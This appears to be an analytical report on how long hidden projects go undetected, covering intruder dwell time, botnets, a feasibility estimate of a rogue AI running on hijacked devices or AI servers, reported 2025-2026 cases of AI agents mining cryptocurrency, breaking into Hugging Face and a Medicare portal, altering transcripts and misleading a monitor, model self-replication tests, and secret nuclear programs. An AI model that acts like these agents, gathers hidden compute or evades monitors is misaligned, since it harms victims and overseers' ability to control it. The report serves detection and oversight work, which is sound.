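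Mandiant, a Google company that investigates break-ins, publishes annual figures on dwell time, the number of days an intruder spends in an organization's network before detection. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) gives a median of 14 days for 2025, up from 11 the year before. The median was 122 days both for espionage and for cases involving North Korean IT workers. Mandiant attributes the overall rise largely to intruders who establish themselves on routers and similar equipment, which security software seldom monitors. Some intrusions using the BRICKSTORM malware family lasted nearly 400 days.

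If detection happened at a constant rate, a median of 14 days would mean a rate of about 18 a year, and a median of 122 days would mean about 2 a year. Both rates are higher than the estimate of 0.3 to 0.7 a year for illegal mines in Malaysia.

However, these medians cover only intrusions that someone found and Mandiant then investigated. Suppose intruders break into 100 companies, and 60 of the companies eventually notice, with a median of 14 days. If each of those 60 had a constant daily chance of noticing, half of all 100 companies would have noticed after about 36 days. If only 40 ever noticed, the published median could still be 14 days, even though most of the companies never noticed.

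Ransomware also shortens the median dwell time. A gang that locks a company's files and demands payment reveals itself, so a short dwell time may mean the gang worked quickly rather than that the company was alert. Intruders who want to stay hidden are more like those in the espionage cases. Even in those cases, the recorded dwell times may be too low, because many organizations delete their logs after 90 days and investigators can't always tell when a long intrusion began.

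Dwell time also covers only the intrusion into one victim's network, not the life of the whole operation. The Raptor Train botnet ran for over three years before anyone identified it, even though its devices stayed infected for only 17 days on average. A company that finds and removes an intruder may not know that the same intruder is in many other networks.

### Mining on hijacked machines

Some botnet operators use hijacked machines for computation rather than to relay traffic. Unit 42's *Eleethub* describes a botnet designed to mine Bitcoin, with additional software to hide the mining from the machines' owners.

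Bitcoin was an odd choice because ordinary servers mine it so slowly. A server might make 100 million guesses a second at Bitcoin's puzzle, while a modern mining machine makes about 200 trillion, so 100,000 hijacked servers would do a twentieth of the work of one mining machine. Criminals who mine on hijacked computers usually choose currencies such as Monero, whose puzzle is designed to suit ordinary processors.

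Mining keeps a processor busy all the time, so it slows the machine down and raises the owner's power or cloud bill. An AI model running on the same machine would have much the same effect. A proxy uses only a little of a machine's capacity, which helps explain how machines could stay in the 911 S5 botnet for years.

### Running an AI model on household devices

A rogue AI could try to use a botnet as its computer. How well this would work depends on the machines. Suppose it controlled 1.8 million TV boxes, XLab's estimate of the size of the Kimwolf botnet, and, as rough assumptions for a cheap box, each had 1 gigabyte of free memory and performed 20 billion operations a second. Kimwolf took part in an attack of nearly 30 terabits a second in December 2025. If Kimwolf produced all of that traffic and every box took part, each box would have sent about 17 megabits a second.

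Kimi K2, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in 2025 for anyone to download, is a reasonable example of a model. It has about 1 trillion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training, and uses 32 billion of them to produce each token, a word or part of a word. Stored at four bits per parameter, it takes up about 500 gigabytes. Some newer models are probably larger, which would make household devices even less suitable.

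The table compares the boxes with an ordinary server and a server built for AI. The comparison assumes an H100 chip performs 10¹⁵ operations a second, as in the earlier estimates for hidden data centers.

| | TV box | Ordinary server | Server with eight H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory for the model | 1 GB | 128 GB | 640 GB |
| Operations per second | 20 billion | 2 trillion | 8,000 trillion |
| Machines needed to hold one copy | 500 | 4 | 1 |
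| Machines needed to match one H100 | 50,000 | 500 | One-eighth of a server |

Together, the TV boxes have enough memory for 3,600 copies of the model. But their combined computing power equals only that of 36 H100s, which is less than five AI servers have.

The boxes would also be slow, because a copy of the model spread across 500 homes has to keep sending intermediate results from one home to another. Kimi K2 processes each token in 61 layers, one after the other. If every layer required two 50-millisecond trips across the internet, a token would take about six seconds and a 1,000-token answer about an hour and 40 minutes. More bandwidth would hardly help, because the messages are small and most of the delay is travel time.

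The botnet could work on many answers at once, so its total output would not be as low as this suggests. But an AI agent usually has to see the result of one step before taking the next, so a task of several hundred steps would still take weeks.

The boxes would also keep dropping out. If each lasted 17 days, like the devices in Raptor Train, a group of 500 would lose one about every 49 minutes. People also switch their TV boxes off at night. Backup copies would solve part of this problem, but they would add traffic between homes and take more work to keep running.

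Training a new model would be harder still. Even if the slow connections caused no delay and the boxes were busy 30 percent of the time, they would need almost three years to perform 10²⁴ operations, the strictest proposed limit on training.

A rogue AI might not need a large model on every machine. A TV box could run a model of about 1 billion parameters by itself, at perhaps a few words a second. Such a model might handle simple, repetitive jobs, but it would be far less capable than Kimi K2.

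A stronger objection is that some household machines are much more powerful than TV boxes. 911 S5 consisted of Windows computers, and some Windows computers have graphics cards for games. If one in 20 of a million hijacked computers had a card that performed 50 trillion operations a second, the cards together would match 2,500 H100s, about 70 times the computing power of all the TV boxes. A card with 12 gigabytes of memory could also run a 20-billion-parameter model on its own. The connections between homes would still be too slow for the cards to work as one large cluster, but a botnet of gaming computers could run many copies of a medium-sized model.

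### Hijacked AI servers and rented ones

A single hijacked server with eight H100s could run all of Kimi K2 with memory to spare. Its chips can exchange data over 400,000 times faster than the TV boxes could. For a rogue AI that wanted to run copies of a large model, a few dozen of these servers would be more useful than any botnet of household devices on record.

Hijacked AI servers are also much harder to keep. At an assumed price of $2.50 per chip per hour, each server would cost $480 a day to rent, so its owner has good reason to check what it is doing. If owners found intruders at the rate implied by Mandiant's 14-day median, a rogue AI with 100 hijacked servers would lose about five a day and would have to keep breaking into new ones. That rate is only a guess for AI servers. It could be too low, because owners probably watch these servers more closely than most office networks, or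 too high, because the median leaves out intruders who were never found.

Household devices could still be useful to a rogue AI as relays and as a source of income. KrebsOnSecurity (2025) reported that Aisuru's operators had started renting out hundreds of thousands of devices as proxies, and that a glut of such proxies was helping AI projects collect data from websites. Prosecutors say Wang earned about $99 million from 911 S5 between 2018 and July 2022, or roughly $22 million a year. At $2.50 per chip per hour, a year's income would rent about 1,000 H100s around the clock, with about 28 times the computing power of the 1.8 million TV boxes. But renting chips requires an account and payments, which would leave records the cloud company could check.

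## AI agents that used computers without permission

In 2025 and 2026, several AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks by themselves, for example by writing and running code, used computing resources without permission. All of them were in training or testing, and their developers could still shut them down. No rogue AI is publicly known to have run a botnet or rented its own chips. The 2025 and 2026 cases are still the first direct evidence of how soon people notice an AI system that uses computers without permission.

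### An agent that mined cryptocurrency

*Let It Flow* (2025), a paper by researchers affiliated with the Chinese technology company Alibaba, describes the training of an agent called ROME. A firewall flagged suspicious traffic from the training servers, some of which looked like cryptocurrency mining. The team first suspected a faulty setting or an outside intruder. When the alerts continued, the researchers compared the alert times with the training logs and found that they matched times when the agent was running code. ROME had diverted some of the chips meant for its training to mining without being instructed to.

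The paper came out at the end of December 2025 but drew wide attention only the following March. It does not give dates for the alerts, so nobody outside the team can calculate how long detection took. Its short account also omits how much computing power the agent diverted. This case is still the closest of the group to an AI system gathering resources, because mining earns money and had nothing to do with the agent's task.

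### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents from the American company OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and data. OpenAI had been testing how well its models could attack computers, with some of its usual safeguards switched off. It had meant to isolate the agents from the internet and from each other.

METR, an outside group that evaluates AI systems, found in its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that many of the agents had accidentally received impossible tasks and looked for a way to cheat. About 1,200 agents used an unsanctioned message board that one of them had set up, and they exchanged over 70,000 messages and files in five days. About 700 went on to join the attack on Hugging Face, mainly to learn how OpenAI's software scored the test. The agents reached the internet through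 flaws in a shared software service and then used passwords that people had left exposed online.

According to OpenAI's technical report, the first message board dates to May 12, when an agent left a note asking others for a missing file. On May 26, agents gained unauthorized internet access, and around that time an OpenAI team saw an agent doing so and using the message board. That observation counts as the first suspicion under the definition used for the earlier cases, and it came more than six weeks before the break-in.

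A security alert on June 27 led staff to the message board again, but they advised that the test did not need to stop. On July 4 the agents' activity overloaded the software service. Responders then discovered that agents had taken administrator control of the service, and rebuilt it. Agents were back on the internet within two days of the rebuilt service going online. The managers in charge of incident response still did not understand that the agents were communicating, or why it mattered, a mistake similar to one American officials had made over Dimona.

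Hugging Face was the first to notice the break-in. The agents began extracting data from its internal systems early on Saturday, July 11. Later that day they ran their first command on one of its machines, and in under 13 hours they had administrator access across several groups of machines. Hugging Face reconstructed about 17,600 actions over four and a half days, 7,677 of them on July 11, according to noze's summary, *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*.

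Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on July 16, dates the detection to earlier that week, so the lag was two to four days. The company credits the detection to software that uses a language model to sort real threats from routine alerts. Hugging Face correctly concluded that AI agents had carried out the attack, but it didn't know whose they were.

OpenAI didn't know that its agents were responsible either. On July 17 it contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer to ask whether the intruder had reached OpenAI's data. Two days later it received an alert about agents attacking its own systems, which had played no part in the Hugging Face break-in. While investigating, OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face passwords in the agents' files and asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Willison (2026) points out in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that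 OpenAI realized its agents were responsible when it learned that Hugging Face had already canceled the passwords.

OpenAI took nine days from the start of the break-in to connect it to its own agents, and did so through an alert about something else. OpenAI's timeline shows no alerts between July 5 and July 19. iTnews' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company* reports that the threat was over and the FBI had been told well before OpenAI noticed.

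The alert came at 12:03 UTC on July 19, and staff began stopping the tests about five and a half hours later, at 17:37. In the meantime, agents read 956 stored passwords and keys, including some belonging to OpenAI's security monitoring tool. OpenAI took ten days to find every running version of the models involved, although it owned the machines and knew what it was looking for. It recorded the whole model family as shut down by July 23, then found another version still running and shut it down on July 29.

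OpenAI disclosed its role on July 21, but a detailed account took longer. Fortune (2026) noted in late July that Hugging Face had published a 23-page report, while OpenAI had added seven bullet points to its original statement. METR's investigation appeared on August 26, more than six weeks after the break-in began.

### The Medicare portal

An OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government website a few weeks before the Hugging Face attack. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the episode from emails and text messages that a minister released to parliament. The agent's task was to research medical spending. Early on June 19, Australian time, it got into a portal that publishes statistics about Medicare, the public health insurance program, and retrieved files that were not public. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had read patients' records.

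Nobody noticed the incident at the time. OpenAI's security team had recorded it by August 12, after a review of billions of past training and testing runs. On September 10, OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, at an inbox for tips from the public. Staff first saw the email the next afternoon. The prime minister's office did not hear about the incident for nine days.

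The public learned of the breach on September 24 from the Prime Minister of Australia's *Press conference* (2026). Four days later, OpenAI apologized in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) and said it should have responded better.

The public did not learn of the breach for 97 days. OpenAI took up to 54 days to detect it, then waited at least 29 more to tell the agency. The public found out 14 days after that. Better monitoring would have shortened only the time OpenAI took to detect the breach.

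### Four incidents in old test records

OpenAI's disclosure in July led Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, to check its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a search through 141,006 test runs for signs that Claude had reached the internet. The review began on July 23 and by the next day had found three incidents, the earliest from April, in which Claude models had broken into the systems of real organizations. Anthropic notified the organizations on July 27 and published its findings on July 30.

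In each case, Claude was told in its instructions that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a faulty configuration had left the connection open. After encountering signs that their targets were real, Claude Opus 4.7 recognized that it was attacking a real company and continued, while an internal research model stopped.

In September, Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident, which had happened in January. Its first search had missed a set of records that staff came across in August while gathering material for METR. The company then scanned about 481 million records and found no other case as serious. The four incidents do not include one that the UK AI Security Institute reported on August 4. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), that incident happened in a test that deliberately gave the model internet access.

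Anthropic found all four incidents only in later review, although the runs lasted between about 10 and 34 hours. An outside security system came closest to detecting one in progress. In that incident, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious program in a public software library, and the library's automatic security system removed it after about an hour. By then 15 computers had run it. Nobody learned from the removal that an AI agent had written the program or was already using a password stolen from one of those computers.

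### The dates side by side

| Case | Start | First alert or finding | Who noticed first | Detailed account | Public disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | Not published | Firewall alert, date not published | Developer | December 2025 | December 2025 |
| Hugging Face | July 11, 2026 | July 13 to 15 at Hugging Face | Victim | July 27 (Hugging Face), August 26 (METR) | July 16; OpenAI's role on July 21 |
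| Medicare portal | June 19, 2026 | By August 12 | Developer, in later review | September 28 | September 24 |
| Anthropic, first three | From April 2026 | July 23 to 24 | Developer, in later review | September 9 | July 30 |
| Anthropic, fourth | January 2026 | August | Developer, in later review | Only a preliminary one by September 9 | September 9 |

In the Hugging Face row, the count starts at the break-in. Starting it at the first message board, on May 12, would make OpenAI's lag 69 days instead of nine.

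### What the victims noticed

Selection bias is a smaller problem for these incidents than for most of the earlier cases, because the developers had logs of their agents' actions and could list intrusions that the victims never saw. Leaving out the January incident, one victim in five detected the intrusion. Hugging Face noticed its intruders, but Services Australia learned of its intruder from OpenAI's email, and the organizations in Anthropic's first report had detected nothing.

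Five cases are too few to give a detection rate, and Hugging Face was an unusual victim. Hundreds of agents took thousands of actions there over several days, while one agent used the Medicare portal for about an hour. Mandiant's 14-day median for ordinary intruders is not much help for such short visits, since the agent has usually left before anyone would look. The list of victims could also be incomplete. Anthropic missed an incident in its own files when it first searched them, and other developers may not have searched as thoroughly.

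The dates also cluster. The January incident went unnoticed for at least six months, then came to light within weeks after OpenAI's disclosure gave Anthropic a reason to search. A constant detection rate fits this pattern poorly, because the rate was close to zero before July 21 and very high afterward.

### Logs and concealment

All the reviews relied on records from the machines the agents ran on. A rogue AI on hijacked or rented computers would leave no such record with its developer. Most of these agents also did little to hide their actions. Anthropic found that Claude never tried to conceal evidence, and a single agent working on an assigned exercise had no obvious need to.

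The Hugging Face attackers researched ways to alter their transcripts because they believed, wrongly, that the scoring software would read them to check for cheating. METR found that about 7 percent of the transcripts it evaluated were false in places, showing a different command from the one the agent had run. All of this was on a small scale, and METR could still work out what had happened. But it had to rely heavily on its own AI agents, which were often unreliable, to read more than a thousand very long transcripts, and some of the attackers' communications were missing from its data.

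An agent can also mislead a monitor without tampering with anything. Anthropic tested whether new software that reviews a model's written reasoning after the fact would have caught the company's own incidents. The software missed the one involving Claude Mythos 5 because the model kept writing that it was in a simulation, and the software treated this as true. Anthropic had taken Claude's stated beliefs largely at face value in July, but by September it had concluded that the model's reasoning was biased toward treating the real internet as simulated.

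The lags in the table probably underestimate how long it would take to detect a system that was trying to stay hidden. They may be too long for agents still inside a laboratory, because the companies have since improved their monitoring. Anthropic reports that its new live monitors reliably catch this kind of behavior, and OpenAI says that the safeguards on its public products would have flagged the Hugging Face attack. Both companies were testing against incidents they already knew about, which is easier than catching a new one. Still, much of the delay at OpenAI came from staff who saw the warnings and did not act on them, which is easier to fix than a lack of detectable signs.

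### Whether models can copy themselves

OpenAI could end the July attack by stopping its test runs and locking away the models' files. Anthropic says that Claude did not copy itself outside the company in its first three incidents. An agent that installed a copy of its model on someone else's machine would be much harder to stop, and researchers have tested whether models can copy themselves this way.

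In *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line* (2024), Pan, Dai and colleagues gave two freely downloadable models tools to run commands and told them to copy themselves. Llama 3.1 70B succeeded in five of ten trials and Qwen 2.5 72B in nine. But the copies ran on the same computer as the original, so the models did not have to break into anything or obtain a new machine.

*RepliBench* (2025), from the UK AI Security Institute, divided the problem of an AI model copying itself into 20 groups of tasks, such as obtaining computing power or a model's files. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model tested, had at least an even chance of succeeding at least once in ten tries in 15 of the 20 groups, and in nine when given the hardest versions of the tasks. The models struggled to pass identity checks at cloud companies and to set up copies that would keep running.

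Palisade Research's *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026) tested whether agents could both break into another machine on a test network and start a working copy of a model there. Qwen3.6-27B, a small model that anyone can download, copied itself in 33 percent of attempts. Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in 81 percent, but it copied a Qwen model because it had no access to its own files. The researchers had deliberately made the target machines vulnerable, and nobody was defending them, so the success rates against real companies would be lower. Stronger models have come out since, which would tend to raise the rates.

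Copying a model leaves a trace in network traffic. At 16 bits per parameter, a 27-billion-parameter model takes up 54 gigabytes, which a one-gigabit-per-second connection can send in about seven minutes. Kimi K2, at 500 gigabytes, would take a little over an hour. A company that watches its outgoing traffic could notice either transfer, but AI developers and cloud customers move files of this size every day. Once the copy was running, the best evidence of it would be on the new machine. The machine's owner would have to notice the intrusion without the developer's logs, which Services Australia and most of the other victims had failed to do.

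## How often hidden projects were found, and after how long

The table puts the main cases side by side. For the Manhattan Project, the confirmation date is the Soviet Union's.

| Project | Start | First suspicion | Confirmation | Public exposure | Scale | What revealed it | Stopped? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dimona | 1958 | April 1958 | December 1960 | December 1960 | Reactor and reprocessing plant | Secondhand tip, then photographs | No |
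| Iraq's electromagnetic program | 1982 | 1979 | Mid-1991 | 1991 | 27,000 people in the whole nuclear program | War, a defector, inspectors | Yes, bombed in 1991 |
| Natanz | 2000 or 2001 | Disputed | By February 2003 | August 2002 | Halls for 50,000 centrifuges | Exile group, intelligence agencies or both | No; bombed in 2025 |
| Al Kibar | 2001 | By 2001 | Spring 2007 | September 2007 | One reactor | Photographs from inside | Yes, bombed in 2007 |
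| Kangson | About 2003, disputed | Unknown | By 2018, disputed | 2018 | One large building | Press report on American intelligence | No |
| Fordow | By 2004 | 2006 | Early 2009 | September 2009 | 3,000 centrifuges | Tunneling, then undisclosed intelligence | No; bombed in 2025 |
| Yongbyon centrifuge hall | April 2009 | None for this building | November 2010 | November 2010 | 2,000 centrifuges | North Korea showed it to a visitor | No |
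| Manhattan Project | 1942 | 1941 | During the war | August 1945 | 125,000 workers at its peak | Volunteer spies | No |
| Biopreparat | By 1974 | 1970s | October 1989 | 1992 | 30,000 employees | Defector | Ordered to end in 1992 |
| Typical illegal mine in Malaysia | Varies | Unknown | About 17 months after the start | After the raid | 25 machines | Missing electricity, heat, complaints | Yes, but the operator often stays free |
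| Supermicro chip diversion (alleged) | By April 2025 | Before the charges | By April 2026 | By April 2026 | $2.5 billion of servers | Not published | Too late for many chips |
| Hidden AI data center | No known case | | | | At most about 1 million chips | | |
| Conficker | November 2008 | Within days | Within days | Within weeks | Up to 4 million addresses | Random scanning | Mostly, in 2009 |
| 911 S5 | 2014 | Unknown | By July 2022 | July 2022 | 19 million addresses over its life | Customers' fraud | Yes, May 2024 |
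| Raptor Train | May 2020 | July 2023 | July 2023 | September 2024 | 60,000 devices at its peak | Traffic from hijacked routers | Yes, September 2024 |
| Kimwolf | August 2025 | September 2025 | Late 2025 | By early 2026 | 1 to 2 million devices | Requests to one web address | For some months |
| OpenAI agents, Hugging Face | May 12, 2026 (message board) | May 26 | July 19 to 21 | July 16 | About 700 attackers | The victim's monitoring software | Yes, July 2026 |
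| OpenAI agent, Medicare portal | June 19, 2026 | By August 12 | By August 12 | September 24 | One agent | Review of old logs | It had already finished |

Nobody has publicly exposed a hidden AI data center, so the row for AI data centers gives only Koopmanschap and Barten's rough upper limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster.

In the state projects, outsiders often had a clue years before they understood it. First suspicion preceded confirmation by nearly three years at Dimona, three at Fordow, about six at Al Kibar, at least ten for Biopreparat and twelve for Iraq's separators. Hindsight exaggerates these gaps, since historians rarely write about clues that led nowhere. But if the dates are roughly right, better analysis of existing evidence would in these cases have helped more than another satellite.

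### Argentina and South Africa

Two further programs show how much a government can miss, or fail to settle.

Argentina began work on a uranium enrichment plant near Pilcaniyeu in 1978. Only about a dozen people in the country knew of the whole project, according to *Separating Isotope Facts from Fallacies*, a comparison of declassified American, British and West German assessments. None of the available assessments from the three countries mentioned the plant before Argentina's president announced it in November 1983. West Germany's intelligence service still left it out of a report on Argentina's nuclear activities in July 1985.

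The CIA claimed in 1985 that it had known about the plant since 1981, although its earlier assessments don't mention it. A former Argentine official said that an American diplomat asked to inspect the site because of satellite images, and that the Argentines staged a misleading visit. If that is true, the Americans found the building but not its purpose. The mistake probably mattered little, because the plant produced no enriched uranium until 1986 and the fuel was likely meant for ships.

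South Africa did build nuclear weapons. In the summer of 1977, Soviet satellites spotted what looked like preparations for a nuclear test in the Kalahari Desert, and Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev told President Carter. American satellites were photographing the site by August 12. The following year, American analysts correctly concluded that South Africa was trying to develop nuclear weapons, but they could not tell how far it had progressed, according to the Wilson Center's *Proliferation Watch* (2013). South Africa continued the program despite international pressure. It began dismantling the program in late 1989, for its own political reasons, and admitted to it in March 1993.

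A government can find a test site, guess its purpose and still not know whether any bombs exist. Vipin Narang, a political scientist who studies how states pursue nuclear weapons, considers South Africa an anomaly among those that hid their programs (MIT's *A look at how countries go nuclear*).

### How accurate the estimates were

Case histories tend to focus on spectacular failures. A few political scientists have tried to correct for this by scoring large numbers of intelligence estimates, including routine ones.

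*Learning to Predict Proliferation* (Miller 2021) scored close to 200 American assessments of other countries' nuclear intentions, written between 1957 and 1966. An assessment counted as correct if the analysts gave an event better than even odds and it happened, or less than even odds and it didn't. Nearly 80 percent were correct. The *Online Appendix for "Learning to Predict Proliferation"* rescores the assessments using another scholar's list of which countries sought nuclear weapons, and finds 75.3 percent correct. With that list, accuracy rose from 48.9 percent in 1957 and 1958 to 82.7 percent in the 1960s.

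Most of the early mistakes were false alarms. In 1957 and 1958 analysts made 32 testable predictions that a country was moving toward nuclear weapons, and only 14 were right. Miller credits the later improvement to learning from these failures. A new spy satellite, which the United States introduced in mid-1959, could also explain it. But analysts had assessed only two of the nuclear programs the satellite was mainly used to monitor, China's and Israel's, both before and after 1958. Their accuracy improved for China and got worse for Israel.

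The overall score of 80 percent covers many countries that never tried to build a bomb, and an analyst could be right about those without detecting anything. In 74 of the 199 assessments counted in the online appendix, the country was taking the step toward nuclear weapons that the analysts were considering. The analysts said so in 57 of those 74, or 77 percent, and missed it in the other 17. The 77 percent is a more relevant measure of detection, but the 74 assessments are not independent tests, because they include repeated judgments about a few dozen countries. They also concern intentions, and an analyst could be right about a country's intentions without knowing where any of its plants were.

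Alex Bollfrass, then a researcher at Harvard, rated American and British agencies even more highly. In an article for Good Authority, a political science website, he reported that their Cold War estimates were correct well over 90 percent of the time, while those of continental European services were wrong half the time. He also reported that underestimates had been ten times as common as overestimates since the 1960s.

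Alexander Montgomery, a political scientist who worked with Adam Mount on the accuracy of nuclear intelligence, examined American intelligence on 16 countries suspected of seeking the bomb between the 1940s and the 1990s. He judged that it had overestimated nine of them, according to Koch in *Weapons grade*. *Misunderestimation* (2006), an early paper from this research, calls the American record uneven.

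The researchers disagree partly because they counted different things. Bollfrass scored estimates, so decades of routine reports can outweigh one large mistake. The same mistake can determine how a whole program is judged in Montgomery's work, which scored countries.

Later evidence can also change which estimates look wrong. In 2010 Montgomery thought the American claim that North Korea had a developed centrifuge program looked dubious, but that November North Korea revealed its centrifuge hall at Yongbyon. At least one of the nine overestimates therefore looks much less like an error now, and other apparent false alarms could turn out the same way.

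Some alarms really were false, though, and had serious consequences. Before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the Defense Intelligence Agency thought that aluminum tubes Iraq was buying were consistent with its earlier centrifuge designs. Enrichment experts at the Department of Energy correctly judged that the tubes were better suited to ordinary rockets, according to the Wilson Center. A search that is quick to flag hidden projects will also flag some that don't exist, and detection rates don't count these errors.

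### Secret plants and the tips that exposed them

*Almost nuclear* (Fuhrmann and Tkach, 2015) lists the enrichment and reprocessing plants that could be found from 1939 to 2012. Of the 31 countries that built one, 21 built at least one in secret. A later version of the data, *Nuclear Latency Dataset* (Fuhrmann, 2016), covers 253 plants and marks those that countries may have built covertly. According to an Arms Control Association review of Narang's *Seeking the Bomb*, he expects many countries that seek nuclear weapons in the future to hide their efforts too.

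Fuhrmann and Tkach's dataset gives the dates of construction and operation for each plant but not when outsiders discovered it, so it can't be used on its own to measure detection lags. Every entry also requires two independent public sources, so a plant known only to one intelligence agency would be missing. Fuhrmann and Tkach accept that some plants may remain secret, but they think the press has a fairly good record of identifying them and expect any that are still hidden to be mostly recent.

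According to Baker, the IAEA has investigated sites that turned out to be undeclared nuclear facilities in four states. Its investigations in Syria, North Korea and Iran began mainly or entirely because of tips from intelligence agencies. In Iraq, it was using special powers that the Security Council had granted after the Gulf War. The agency's ordinary procedures did not lead it to the sites in any of the four states.

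Nearly all of this happened in states without the Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors wider access, so the tally is weak evidence of how well the current rules work. Baker found only one known case of a state pursuing a weapons program while applying the protocol. That state was Iran, and inspectors did detect undeclared activity there. The protocol may have deterred other states, they may not have wanted to cheat, or one may have cheated without being detected.

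### Estimating the detection rate

The simplest estimate of the detection rate, *h*, is

*h* = projects found / total years that all the projects spent hidden

Outsiders confirmed Natanz after about 2 years, Dimona after 2.7, Fordow after 5, Al Kibar after 6 and Iraq's electromagnetic program after 9. That makes five discoveries in a combined 24.7 years of hiding, or 0.20 per year of hiding. If the detection rate is constant, this is the value that makes the observed lags most likely.

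Two other plants became known only because their operators revealed them, the Yongbyon hall after 1.6 years and Pilcaniyeu after about 5.3. They belong in the count because outsiders had a combined 6.9 years to find them and apparently didn't. They add those years to the total time hidden but add no discoveries. Kangson adds one discovery and 15 years, assuming that it was an enrichment plant from 2003 and that nobody outside was confident of this before 2018.

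The last two rows of the table add imaginary plants that have been secret for 15 years each and that nobody has found.

| Plants counted | Found | Years hidden | Detection rate per year | Median lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five that outsiders confirmed | 5 | 24.7 | 0.20 | 3.4 years |
| Plus two that their operators revealed | 5 | 31.6 | 0.16 | 4.4 years |
| Plus Kangson | 6 | 46.6 | 0.13 | 5.4 years |
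| Plus two undiscovered plants | 6 | 76.6 | 0.08 | 8.8 years |
| Plus three undiscovered plants | 6 | 91.6 | 0.07 | 10.6 years |

The estimate falls by two-thirds from the first row to the last, although the dates of the five original cases stay the same. The difference comes from selection bias, since a historian who studies only exposed projects would get the estimate in the first row.

Some of these entries could change in the other direction. If the CIA did identify Pilcaniyeu in 1981, the second row goes back up to 0.20. American intelligence may also have been sure about Kangson long before a journalist reported it. On the other hand, Iraq counts as a discovery here, although its project was found only because of a war.

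The estimate also rests on only five discoveries. Even if every date were exact and no plant were missing, chance alone would leave a 90 percent interval of about 0.08 to 0.37 around the first figure. Given both problems, a fair range for the detection rate of a secret nuclear plant is 0.05 to 0.3 a year, which implies a median lag of between 2 and 14 years. The rate of 0.3 used in earlier examples is therefore at the optimistic end.

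One outside check fits this range. Baker reports that the United States accused Russia of violating a treaty about five years after Russia began work on a missile the treaty banned. Russia seems to have kept testing the missile for two years after the accusation. American agencies may have known about the violation well before they said so, which would make the actual time to detection shorter.

### How many projects remain undiscovered

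Nobody can count projects that are still secret, but there are ways to judge whether two or three is a reasonable guess.

Baker gives two reasons to expect that few nuclear weapons projects remain undiscovered. States usually want nuclear weapons for deterrence and prestige, and secret weapons provide neither. Of the ten countries that have built them, only Israel and South Africa were slow to announce that they had. Governments also change, and new leaders often have reasons to reveal what their predecessors did.

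These are good reasons to doubt that a decades-old secret nuclear arsenal exists. They are weaker for a plant that has not yet produced a bomb, because its owner has every reason to keep it secret until it does. But such plants would mostly be young, as Fuhrmann and Tkach expect, and so would have had less time to escape detection. Three undiscovered plants, each five years old, would lower the rate only from 0.13 to 0.10.

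Defeated or overthrown governments provide a partial check, because investigators can compare what existed with what outsiders had known. In Iraq, inspectors uncovered an enrichment program that nobody had identified. In Syria, they verified 73 tonnes of uranium metal almost 19 years after the airstrike, though Israel and the United States had been watching the stockpile for the last two of those years. Both governments had been under suspicion for years, and outsiders still missed something large. They probably also missed something in countries they were watching less closely.

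Another way around the problem is to estimate how large a project could stay hidden, rather than how long it could. The National Academies tried to make a very rough estimate of the largest secret stock or production of nuclear material that might escape detection, much as Koopmanschap and Barten did for AI chips. Such an estimate doesn't depend on which cases historians know about, but it requires good records of how much material or how many chips exist, and it cannot show how soon anyone would find the hidden ones.

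### Why one rate does not fit every project

The average detection rate for botnets is misleading because the noisy ones were found much faster than the quiet ones. The four in the table ran for a combined 11.4 years or so before they were found, a rate of 0.35 a year. Conficker and Kimwolf, which were noisy, lasted only a few months between them, a rate of around 10 a year. 911 S5 and Raptor Train, which quietly relayed traffic, lasted about 11 years between them, a rate of 0.18 a year. These rates are crude because each group has only two cases, but the quiet botnets were apparently about as hard to find as a nuclear plant.

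Averaging the detection rates of easy and hard cases overstates how likely long-hidden projects are to be found. Suppose half of all projects are easy to find, with a detection rate of 0.4 a year, and half are hard, with a rate of 0.05. Outsiders would find 69 percent of the projects within ten years, whereas applying the average rate of 0.225 to every project would give 89 percent. By then they would have found almost all of the easy projects, so nearly all of those still hidden would be hard ones.

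Detection rates can also change with technology. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (2025) simulates competition between tools that help a state build in secret and tools that help others detect it. Advanced computing and precision manufacturing are getting easier to obtain, but software is also getting better at analyzing satellite images and trade records. The simulated scenarios differ widely depending on how fast AI improves, so a rate estimated from cases between 1958 and 2018 could be too high or too low for a project that starts now.

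### What made projects easier to find

In the nuclear cases, outsiders did not always find bigger projects sooner. Natanz and Iraq's program were both huge, but outsiders found Natanz after about two years and Iraq's program after nine, longer than they took to find the much smaller Fordow. Natanz stood out because it involved an enormous excavation in open desert, while Iraq began its work inside a known research center and used a method that analysts had dismissed.

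Researchers also disagree about how a program's size affects detection. Bollfrass found that agencies judged larger and more complex nuclear programs less accurately. Miller, in separate work, argues that having a nuclear energy program makes a parallel weapons program more likely to be detected. They could both be right. A country with many reactors attracts more attention, so outsiders are more likely to notice that something is wrong, but they also have more buildings and people to assess.

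**Insiders.** The number of people involved is also a poor guide to how long a project stays hidden. About a dozen people knew everything about Pilcaniyeu, which stayed hidden for five years until the government announced it, while Biopreparat had 30,000 employees and stayed hidden for fifteen. Yet people provided the decisive evidence, or much of it, for Dimona, Al Kibar, Iraq and Biopreparat. One person with evidence and a way to reach a foreign government was enough. This supports Koopmanschap and Barten's suggestion that governments use whistleblower programs to help find hidden data centers, since such programs make that contact easier.

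**Prior suspicion.** There is better evidence that attention improves accuracy. In the online appendix, forecasts about countries identified as intelligence targets in 1958 became about 70 percentage points more accurate between the 1950s and the 1960s, after allowing for other differences between countries. Accuracy for the other countries rose by about 14 points, which could be chance. Forecasts about the targets also had much more room to improve, because the early ones had been worse than guessing.

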